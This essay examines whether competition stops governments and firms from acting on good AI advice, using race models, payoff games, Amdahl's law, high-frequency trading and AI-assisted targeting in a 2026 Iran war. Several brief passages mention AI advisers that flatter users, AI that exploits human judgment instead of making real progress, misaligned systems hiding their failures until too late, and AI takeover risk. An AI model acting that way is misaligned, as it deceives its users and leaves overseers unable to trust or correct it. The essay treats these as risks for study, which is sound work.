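# Competitive pressure as a barrier to acting on AI-assisted reflection

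## Why might good AI advisers not be enough?

Some people who study the future of AI expect it to help humanity decide what a good future would be. They hope that AI advisers, meaning AI systems that people consult on what to do or value, will become better than any human at tracing consequences and weighing moral arguments. If so, humanity can leave many of its hardest questions until the advisers are ready. One objection is that competition can keep people from acting on good advice. A government that stops to think, or gives up a profitable policy because its adviser has found something wrong with it, may lose ground to a rival that does neither. If this happens often enough, the rival's choices will shape the future instead of the government's.

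Competitive pressure is a worry during the transition, the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to outperforming people at nearly all of it. Most discussion of the dangers of that period is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that the people responsible for it intend. A misaligned superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) might take control from people who could not stop it. Competitive pressure is a separate problem that would remain even if engineers solved alignment completely.

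### The deferral argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe the deferral argument, mainly to dispute parts of it. According to this argument, alignment is the only problem worth working on before somebody builds a superintelligence. If the superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over, and whatever people had prepared on other matters, such as the rights of digital minds or the ownership of resources in space, will make no difference. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve those other problems better than they would have without it.

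Deferring work until better AI is available is plainly right for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today achieves little, because AI will soon do far more. The philosopher MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that deferral works in many cases but not all. The exceptions he and Moorhouse describe are mostly about timing. Before good advisers exist, somebody might seize power with the help of a half-capable AI, or the chance to strike a bargain might pass. Competitive pressure could stop people from acting on good advice even if the advisers arrived in time.

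Time is short because of the intelligence explosion, the very fast AI progress that results when AI does the work of improving AI. Better AI finds better training methods, which produce better AI again, without needing more chips. This loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of that is about even, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. They estimated in early 2025 that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. Once AI research effort matches human effort, a century of technological progress could therefore fit into a decade, even if AI's growth slowed considerably.

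Human deliberation does not speed up to match the pace of events. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier.

### What an adviser could add

Reflection here means working out, alone or together, what one has reason to want before taking steps that are hard to undo. AI could help with much of this. Some moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts, and some from reasoning errors that people would admit to if someone pointed them out. According to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, AI seems well suited to resolving both, and it might also find arguments that no human would have thought of. Some evidence suggests that conversation with an AI can change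 people's beliefs. In one experiment the essay cites, brief dialogues with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. That experiment tested beliefs about facts, and values may be harder to change.

After an intelligence explosion, people might soon face the decision whether to begin settling other star systems, for example. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending a one-kilogram probe towards each of the roughly 10 billion reachable galaxies, at 99% of the speed of light, would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. At that speed, probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade.

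An adviser could help with the factual side of such a decision, like whether a later generation could undo a settlement once it had begun, and with the question of what the settlements are for. People who agree today that health and wealth are good may agree only about means. Forethought's example is a life designed for maximum pleasure, which might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants would see little to admire in it. A health ministry can ignore that dispute because both sides want people cured, but it matters to whoever decides what the probes carry. A competent and honest adviser might well recommend waiting.

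The best-known proposal for waiting on this scale is the long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and postpones irreversible choices while it works out what to aim for. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* credits the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill with arguing for it, and suggested lengths run from centuries to perhaps a million years. Under the proposal, humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe before it began to reflect, but rivalries could continue after that. Even in a world with almost no risk of extinction, two powers could both want the asteroids, and one that spent three centuries in thought might find that the other had taken them.

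### Four steps from advice to outcome

Advice can improve the world only if it is good and the person deciding hears it, believes it, and can follow it without losing too much.

An AI adviser might flatter its user and confirm whatever he already thinks. It might also never be consulted. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best publicly available models, and officials already choose their human advisers largely for loyalty and shared ideology. An adviser's conclusions can also be hard to believe. Forethought compares conveying the results of millions of years of superhuman reflection to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. And someone who does accept a moral conclusion may not care about it, because he wants more of the things he already likes.

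These may be the larger obstacles. But even if the advisers are competent and honest, and every leader consults one, believes it and wants to follow its advice, things might still not go well. Forethought allows that even if nearly everyone were motivated by the same moral view, society could fail to bring about what that view favors, because something like natural selection might shape the future rather than anybody's deliberation.

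A milder version of this problem may already exist. A commenter on the online essay *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* says that plenty of people can see that building superintelligence right now is not the best idea, but they have no means of coordinating the world. If the commenter is right, these people lack leverage, and more advice would not give them any unless it was about how to coordinate.

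The star systems show how the last step can fail even when the others succeed. Suppose two governments can launch probes, and each has an adviser that recommends fifty years of reflection first. One waits and the other launches. MacAskill suggested to 80,000 Hours that settled systems may be easy to defend even against a much richer attacker. Probes travelling close to the speed of light are also impossible to overtake. If both points hold, the timing of the launch could fix the distribution of power permanently, and the government that waited would finish its reflection after the other had claimed the resources. A government that foresees this has a reason to launch in year one, even if it believes the advice.

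### The objection in four premises

The objection can be put like this:

1. Reflection takes time, or rules out some profitable actions.
2. Some rivals will skip it.
3. Skipping it brings lasting power.
4. Good advisers do not remove this advantage.

So good advice may not shape the outcome, even where people hear it and believe it.

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists adequate reflection on the good among the things that intense competition might erode, along with leisure and concern for the weak. He also raises the possibility that less reflective or less cautious agents have a competitive advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. This is one item in a list of several, and he does not try to show that it is true.

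MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways in which competitive pressure would work. If a technology speeds growth but is dangerous, whoever cuts corners grows faster and ends up with a larger share of the world. More conscientious actors, seeing this, may also lower their own standards to keep up, since they would otherwise lose influence.

Premise 1 contains two different costs. If the only cost of reflection is time, an adviser that thinks thousands of times faster than a person could make it trivial. But suppose the adviser needs one second to conclude that a very profitable kind of digital worker probably suffers and that nobody should build it. The actor that listens has lost no time and has still given up the profit. How much of the cost is of the first kind is the matter of *Does faster thinking by AI relieve the pressure of time?*

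Competitive pressure to skip reflection depends on having rivals. A single power with no competitors could reflect for as long as it pleased, though it would bring other dangers because nobody could correct it. A careless actor here means a company, state or person that acts without the deliberation others think necessary, whatever its motives. It may simply fear that the other side will go first. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives reasons both to expect and to doubt that rivals would skip reflection. The United States might hold back while China went fast, but the leaders of both countries would probably dislike an intelligence explosion that threatened their place at the top of the existing order. Some of the evidence is already available, and the section *Have rivals made developers and governments cut deliberation short?* discusses it.

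The argument depends heavily on the word "lasting" in premise 3. Technological leads usually fade, and if this one did too, a careful actor could stop to think, fall behind and catch up later. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill expects otherwise because growth during an intelligence explosion would be faster than exponential, so a lead of a few months at the start could become a very large gap at the peak. The leader could use that gap to build solar farms around the Sun and collect roughly a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth. Even after the laggard caught up in technology, it would never have as many resources.

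That would be a case of lock-in, a state in which nobody can change the prevailing values or the distribution of power any longer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) favours a looser definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world locks in when large uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. This definition also covers rulers who could change course but never will, which would feel much the same to those who lost the race.

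AI could make lock-in of values easier as well. A dominant power could align an AI system to a constitution, give it the means of enforcement, keep copies in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors had not drifted. MacAskill, who wrote that essay, expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, and he thinks most of that will come from things other than human extinction or AI takeover. It is one person's estimate. If it is anywhere near right, though, the stakes of premise 3 are high, and the place to test it is *When does stopping to think cost an actor its position?*

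Premise 4 is the easiest to dispute, because advisers might do more than inform each actor separately. The 2026 post *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* describes a hopeful scenario in which AI systems that reason well recognise an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as dangerous, advise against it, and perhaps help people arrange a pause. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* adds tools for finding agreements between parties with competing interests and for checking that each side keeps to them. These tools would directly make good advice less risky to follow, since an actor can wait more safely if it knows that the others are waiting too.

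Against this, the careless would have advisers too, and would be asking them how to win. There is also an awkward possibility that the best advice for a careful actor is to race now and do its thinking after it has won. So premise 4 depends on two further questions: *What happens when careful and careless actors have the same advisers?* and *Could people compete through their AIs and reflect afterwards?*

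If all four premises hold, the natural remedy is an agreement to wait. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about races that every participant would prefer to slow down, because they all want the same solution. He is much less optimistic about rivals who value growth for its own sake, since they have nothing to gain from slowing down and no bargain would persuade them to. An agreement would have to work for both kinds of rival, and its value would depend on how much time for reflection it gave them and whether they could still reach it once one of them was clearly winning.

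## When does stopping to think cost an actor its position?

Most formal work on this question concerns races to build a dangerous technology, in which competitors give up safety for speed. Reflection differs from safety, but an actor that pursues either one loses ground to its competitors. The safety models show fairly precisely what makes that loss large or small.

### A race in which safety costs speed

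Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called μ. It then chooses how safely to work, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. So a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

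A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, or *e*. When enmity is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team slightly lowers its safety level, *s*, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the reduction also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* with *n* teams. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). This is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

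The table applies their formulas with μ = 1. At that value, a team that drops all precautions gains an advantage equal to the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
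| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the chance of disaster in every column, and so do extra teams in the cases shown here. But if capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of many teams is seldom weak. With μ = 6 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

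Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. When teams know where everyone stands, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Public rankings of AI models provide this kind of information.

When everybody knows everything, a leader that is ahead of the second team by Δ can work at a safety level of Δ/*e*, where *e* is enmity, and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader works at 0.6. The runner-up could draw level only by dropping its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome that it values at one half. The expected value is the same, so it has no reason to try to catch up. At an enmity of 1, the same lead would allow half as much safety.

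In this model the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the winner between close rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest in which the better-placed country is only more likely to win. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose between racing and a moratorium, and racing against a country that has paused helps less when the technology is more uncertain. For two equally placed countries, the paper's formulas raise the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the uncertainty parameter is 0.1, but only to 54% if it is 1. The incentive to race also depends on the size of the winner's advantage. A country that loses safely may keep most of what it cares about, which would leave it little reason to risk a disaster for the rest. The paper argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

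The length of the race also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams earn money from intermediate products in every round, and a team that works unsafely loses that income if others find out. In a long race, this income could add up to more than the final prize.

The hopeful results depend on actors being able to tolerate losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable.

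### From safety to reflection

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the Armstrong model to a promise by AI firms to share exceptional profits. It notes that the model can cover a more general notion of disaster. A future built on badly mistaken values could count as one. "Safety" would then mean the chance that the winner had thought carefully enough to avoid that future, and the formulas would stay the same.

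I would not lean on that translation too hard.

A team that skips safety work knows that its own AI may fail, but a government that skips reflection usually thinks its values are already fine, so it believes it is giving up nothing. Only an actor that already doubts its aims faces the trade-off that Armstrong and his co-authors describe. A government without those doubts will cut reflection further than their model predicts, and it may never find out that it was wrong.

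Unlike safety precautions, reflection could also change enmity. If two governments think hard and end up with more similar aims, each should mind the other's victory less. But reflection could have the opposite effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which players disagree about how risky each one's AI would be, which gives them more reason to get there first. An actor proud of its own deliberation could fall into a similar trap. It would trust itself to use a victory well, so it would think its winning especially important and cut the deliberation short to win.

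### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how an actor's best choice can depend on what its rival does. Two governments compete, and each can either reflect or race. Each government values its own win at 100 if it has reflected and 60 if it has not. It values a rival's win at 50 if the rival has reflected and 20 if the rival has not. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one reflects, its chance of winning falls to 20%.

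| One government's expected payoff | Rival reflects | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It reflects | 75 | 36 |
| It races | 58 | 40 |

The 36, for example, is 20% of 100 plus 80% of 20. If the rival reflects, reflecting is better, by 75 to 58. If the rival races, racing is better, by 40 to 36. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will do what is best for both if it is sure enough that the other will too. Here it needs to be only about 19% sure. If the rival reflects with probability *p*, reflecting yields 36 + 39*p* and racing yields 40 + 18*p*, so reflecting is better when *p* is above 4/21.

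If an unreflective win is worth 90 instead of 60 and nothing else changes, racing yields 82 against a reflective rival and 55 against another racer. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, although both governments would prefer the 75 they get when both reflect to the 55 they get when both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a government certain that its rival will reflect still does better by racing.

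The switch happens at 81.25, and below 52 reflecting is better even against a racer. So a great deal depends on the value of an unreflective win relative to a reflective one, and AI advisers could move that value in either direction. They could lower it by showing a government how badly its current plans might turn out. They could also raise it, because a leader who expects to consult excellent advisers after winning loses less by ignoring them now.

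Whether reflecting is worthwhile also depends on the lone reflector's chance of winning. In the first version of the game, raising that chance from 20% to 25% is enough to make reflecting at least as good as racing, whatever the rival does. In the second version, it would have to reach about 44%.

In the second version, even an honest and competent adviser working only for its client's goals would recommend racing, and so would the rival's adviser. In the first version, it would recommend racing to any client who put the chance of a reflective rival below 19%. Both governments would follow correct advice and end up with less than they could have had. An adviser could suggest looking for a deal, but a deal would change the game and require the rival's agreement.

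There is limited evidence on how AI systems play such games. In an experiment in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models played companies in a repeated race. A safe round moved a company forward by 1 and an unsafe round by 1.5, but each unsafe round increased the risk of a setback if the company won. Players did not know how many rounds there would be. The models showed extreme policies, while human players varied more. If this carries over to real decisions, it would make the models worse advisers, because in the first version above, racing and reflecting differ by only four points against a rival that races.

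### Is it an arms race at all?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks people call AI an arms race far too readily. In her version of an arms race, a player spends 1 unit to build weapons, and whoever has more weapons takes the other's 10 units, so building is always the better move. She contrasts this with a "suicide race", where everything is destroyed if anyone builds, and a rival's decision to build is therefore no reason to build as well.

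Her intermediate case gives any building a 50% chance of destroying everything. Building alone is then worth −1, both building is worth −6 to each, and standing by while the other builds is worth −10. If neither builds, nobody loses anything. Each player wants to do whatever the other does, as in the first version of the example above, but holding back is much harder to justify here, because a player has to be at least 80% sure that the other will hold back too.

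With Grace's payoffs, the game is an ordinary arms race if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and a suicide race if it is above 90%. She made up the payoffs, and realistic ones would move these boundaries, but her point still holds. Whether "we have to race because they will" is true depends on the payoffs and the chance of disaster, and people who make this argument seldom give numbers for either.

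More surprisingly, in a model where safety work also helps the opponent, a player does best by putting everything into safety, even though going from no safety to full safety cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to 0%. In this model, misaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. The opponent puts everything into speed and is more likely than the player to lock in something terrible. But half of the player's safety work carries over to the opponent, and a much safer victory for the opponent is worth more to the player than a 50% chance of winning without any safety work of its own.

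The results of reflection would probably transfer to rivals less evenly than alignment techniques would. If one government's advisers discover that a later generation could not undo a space settlement, a rival can use that finding as easily as an alignment technique. But a conclusion about what the settlements are for helps only if the rival accepts it.

Grace also points out that countries hold back from some valuable technologies without any treaty. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or human genetic modification, though she thinks these would make a country more competitive. This is decent evidence that competitive pressure is weaker than simple theory suggests. But cloning would take a generation to give a country any advantage, and that advantage was never likely to be decisive.

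The belief that a race is under way can also cause one. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi dislikes the race framing but concedes that people in Washington already think and talk that way. In an assurance game that may be enough, because two governments that would both rather reflect will race if each has heard often enough that the other is racing.

### Races without a finish line

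MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a safety-growth trade-off in which careless actors come to own more of the world simply by growing faster. Unlike the models so far, this trade-off doesn't depend on there being one prize or one finish.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that two economies start out equal. One adopts a dangerous technology and doubles every year, while the other declines it and grows by 50% a year. After ten years, the first economy has about 95% of their combined output, although no single year of caution was decisive.

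The technology's danger does not necessarily offset the careless economy's advantage. If the technology has a 5% chance each year of ruining whoever uses it, the careless economy still has about a 60% chance of surviving a decade. In the other 40% of cases, the careful economy is the only one left, provided that the ruin stops at the border. If there are a dozen careless economies with independent risks, some of them will almost certainly survive, and the careful one will still end up with a small share of the world economy. If the ruin spreads to everybody, caution does not protect the careful economy.

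The outlook is worse for reflection than for safety in one respect, because unsafe technology sometimes harms its users, while mistaken values need not slow growth at all. An economy in which no one has ever asked whether its digital workers suffer could keep outgrowing the others indefinitely.

### Spending a lead

A leader has more room to stop and think. In Armstrong's model it can use its lead to improve safety, and it might use some of it for reflection. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China (Plan A), but it also sketches what happens without an agreement. Under Plan C, or "burn the lead", the United States keeps racing China but uses part of its lead on regulation and safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*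 that these safeguards cannot slow development by more than a few months, because otherwise China wins.

Kokotajlo does not think a few months are enough even for alignment. Misaligned AI systems could hide their failures until it was too late, and developers would probably have to stop several times and redo some of their work. He expects alignment to take more than a year, and he doubts that a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives the leading company two to nine months under Plan C. He allows one to three years under Plan B, in which the American government secures the time, and ten years under Plan A. He estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anybody makes an effort.

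All of those months are for alignment. A leader that is unsure whether its AI is safe will presumably deal with that before asking what the AI should be for. If the lead is too short for alignment, no time is left for reflection unless the same advisers can work on both at once.

Rivals will also react when they see the leader slow down. Kokotajlo argues that a slower America would mean a slower China, because much of China's progress comes from American ideas that it gets through publications, leaks, probable espionage and distillation (training one model on another's output). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that fits this argument, called "fast follow", which includes working hard to catch up in chip production.

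This argument works better for a permanent slowdown than for a pause. During a pause, a follower seven months behind still has seven months of the leader's work to copy. It would run out of work to copy only once the leader's lead was gone. Kokotajlo himself grants that China might catch up a little.

The leader could try to lengthen its lead instead. Plan B adds attempts to degrade Chinese AI, possibly by sabotage, which gains time but brings conflict. The AI developer Anthropic favours tighter export controls on chips, and argues that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed if America's advantage in computing power is secure. It has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely, partly because smuggling leaves even the Chinese government unsure where its chips are, so it could not prove its good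 faith. But he agrees with Anthropic that China may come to want a deal once it realises it will not catch up.

Reducing enmity is an easier way for a leader to gain time to think than extending its lead. Under the Δ/*e* formula, halving enmity helps the leader as much as doubling its lead. If a leader could convince its rivals that they would keep their security and a fair share of the gains, they would have less reason to take risks to stop it, and the leader would have more time to think.

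### How large are the leads?

According to the research group Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

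Other reports give the gap as a difference in performance, which makes it sound trivial. Caixin Global (2026) cites a difference of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. These figures may describe much the same gap. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That lag is 8 points on its index, where GPT-5.2 scores about 152. So a difference of some 5% in score can represent four months of work, and a leader that pauses uses up that time.

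The estimates in months are also imprecise. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that companies release models in jumps, so a lagging model rarely has an exact match among the earlier leaders. Comparing it with the next model above or below misstates the gap in one direction or the other, and fitting smooth curves seems the least bad solution. The rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company's internal lead may be longer or shorter.

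Companies' leads over one another are even less secure. Since 2024, OpenAI and Google have each been slightly ahead of the frontier's general trend at times and about six or seven months behind it at other times. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. In Armstrong's model with full information, only the gap between first and second place matters to the leader, but that gap shrinks as the number of teams grows. It averages a quarter of μ with three teams and about 3% of μ with thirty. An American company that paused alone would have to worry about its American rivals before its Chinese ones.

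An actor with a seven-month lead could not take the year or more that Kokotajlo thinks alignment needs, let alone decades for moral inquiry, without losing its lead. It might be able to spend a few weeks thinking seriously before one irreversible decision. The value of those weeks depends on how much thinking AI can do in that time.

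## Does faster thinking by AI relieve the pressure of time?

Three months gives a government little time to think, but an AI might be able to do years of thinking in that time. If an AI adviser works through an argument 50 times as fast as a person, it could do 12.5 years of serial thinking, in which each step builds on the one before, during a three-month lead. Even in three weeks, it could do almost three years' worth. The 50-fold speed is a guess, though other people make similar ones. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that AI systems no more capable than the best human experts might run over 30 times faster than people. At 30 times human speed, an AI could do 7.5 years of thinking in three months.

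If AI did all the thinking, a careful actor would hardly have to choose between reflecting and staying ahead, but part of a deliberation may have to run at human pace. Suppose a deliberation would take people ten years, and the government needs one of those years to consult citizens, hold votes and give people time to accept the conclusion. Faster AI doesn't shorten that year. At 50 times human speed, AI would do the other nine years of work in just over two months, so the whole deliberation would take about 14 months, nearly five times the lead.

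The part of a job that nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can be finished. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table shows how long the ten-year deliberation would take.

| Share that must run at human pace | AI 50 times as fast as people | AI 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 months | 4 days |
| 1% | 3.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 10% | 14 months | 12 months |
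| 25% | 32 months | 30 months |

Once the human share reaches a tenth, making AI 20 times faster saves only about two months. For the deliberation to fit into a three-month lead with AI working at 50 times human speed, the human steps could take no more than about 19 days in total.

### Which parts of reflection need people?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that faster technological progress is like slowing down everything that does not speed up with it. They imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening to people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect superintelligent advisers to help, perhaps a lot. But human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions, and institutions that learn by trial and error over a human lifetime would learn too slowly.

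Thinking about what to aim for may be less affected by this than other kinds of work. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, has suggested that AI could speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science and technology, because philosophers and strategists don't have to wait for experimental results. He called the idea plausible but said he was unsure what followed from it. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect mathematics and computer science to accelerate more than drug development or high-energy physics. If Dai is right, good arguments about how to use a new technology might be ready before the technology is.

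Dai also sees a problem with his own suggestion, because nobody knows how to judge progress in philosophy except by human judgment, and an AI might find it easier to exploit that judgment than to make real progress. A drug trial can show that a drug works even if no one understands why, but there is no equivalent test for an argument about the moral standing of digital minds. Somebody has to read the argument, look for flaws and perhaps come back to it a week later. Even if an AI adviser were honest, its readers would still need time to find out whether it was right.

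The human steps also differ in how far AI could compress them. An AI could complete a first round of consultation very quickly by interviewing every adult in a country during the same week. Further rounds have to come one after another, because people need to hear what others said before they can respond. Three rounds of a month each would use up the entire lead. People can also learn some things only by living with an arrangement. For example, it takes about 18 years to find out how children turn out when AI systems do most of the work of raising them.

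An AI might avoid some of the waiting by simulating the deliberation and reporting what people would have concluded. This could work well for factual questions about public opinion. It works less well for getting people to accept a conclusion, because they would have to trust that deliberating would have persuaded them.

The slow steps are mostly those that involve many people, and some actors can skip them more easily than others. A ruler who has to convince only himself might settle in an afternoon what would take a democracy several elections. In the table, an actor whose human steps make up 1% of the deliberation finishes in under four months, while one that consults more widely, and whose human steps make up 10%, takes 14 months. Faster AI therefore gives the first actor a relative advantage and the second a reason to consult fewer people. If a careful government responds to time pressure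 by cutting consultation, it may still think hard, but only a small group and its machines will do the thinking.

### When events speed up too

Rivals also have fast AI, and their use of it shortens the time available to respond. The deadline therefore does not stay fixed as AI becomes faster, contrary to the assumption so far.

Suppose a decision that once allowed 90 days must now be made in nine because events move faster. An AI that runs at 50 times human speed can fit 450 days of human thinking into those nine days, five times as much as a person could have done in the original 90. But a cabinet or parliament has only a tenth of the time it used to have. The advice may well be better than before, but the people who receive it have less time to argue with it.

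MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an accelerated Cuban Missile Crisis in which President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. An adviser 50 times as fast as a person could do almost 17 hours of human work in that time, but Kennedy would still have to read the result, question it and make up his mind within the same 20 minutes.

### The race for speed in financial markets

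A race for speed has already removed human deliberation almost entirely from some stock trading. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced the race to the fact that most exchanges process orders continuously and one at a time, in order of arrival. When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index rises in Chicago, the offers to sell a fund that tracks the same index in New York are briefly out of date. The trader whose order reaches New York first can buy at the old price and make a nearly riskless profit, while the next to arrive gets nothing, even if the gap between them is far too small for a person to notice.

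Budish and his co-authors found that the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, while the profit on each one hardly changed. In most markets competition shrinks easy profits, but here it only raised the speed a firm needed to collect them. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. The traders who posted the outdated offers lost money in these races, so they had to offer everyone else worse prices to cover the loss.

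A human trader cannot consider a trade in seven milliseconds, so firms do their thinking beforehand, when they write the trading rules, and programs then make the trades. A firm that asked a person to approve each of these trades would lose every race to faster firms, and slowing down alone would help neither the firm nor the market.

As a remedy, Budish and colleagues propose holding auctions at fixed intervals, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrived during each interval and settle them together at a single price. A trader with a one-millisecond advantage would then benefit from it only if the news came in the last millisecond of the interval, or about 1% of the time. Even then, several fast traders might receive the news in time, and they would have to compete on price rather than speed.

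A tenth of a second is too short for reflection, but the rule works because everyone waits equally, so nobody loses their position by waiting. A similar rule for decisions about AI or space would need intervals of months or years and somebody to enforce it. An exchange can decline to process an order before the auction, but no institution has that kind of control over the United States and China. Traders who lose a race get another chance within minutes, but a government that loses a race for permanent control of resources may not, so it has a much stronger reason to break the rule.

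### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

War offers an example of people keeping the final decision while the work around it speeds up. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that American forces used the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System to find targets and help choose weapons. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Anthropic's AI model Claude became part of the system in late 2024. Commanders can use it to rank targets, such as missile batteries, by importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

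American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and by the White House's count American forces had hit more than 13,000 after 38 days. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one about every four minutes over the whole period. These averages don't show how long anyone had to review a target, because many people worked at once and planners may have prepared some of the lists before the war. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported in September that more than 100,000 military personnel use Maven. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official interviewed by O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, described the time for reviewing targets as exceedingly small.

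Commanders wanted this speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI let American leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by a serving Air Force officer, quotes his claim that work which used to take hours or days now takes seconds. It also cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that AI had cut the delay before threat intelligence reached the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The earlier warning gives pilots more time to consider how to avoid a threat.

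The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, on the first day of the war, has done the most to make people worry about AI-assisted targeting. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Other counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 170. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). American officials have confirmed their country's involvement to several news organisations, but the Pentagon had not published its own findings by November 26.

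The accounts mostly agree that American records were out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note about it. The people choosing targets never saw the note because the computer systems did not share information.

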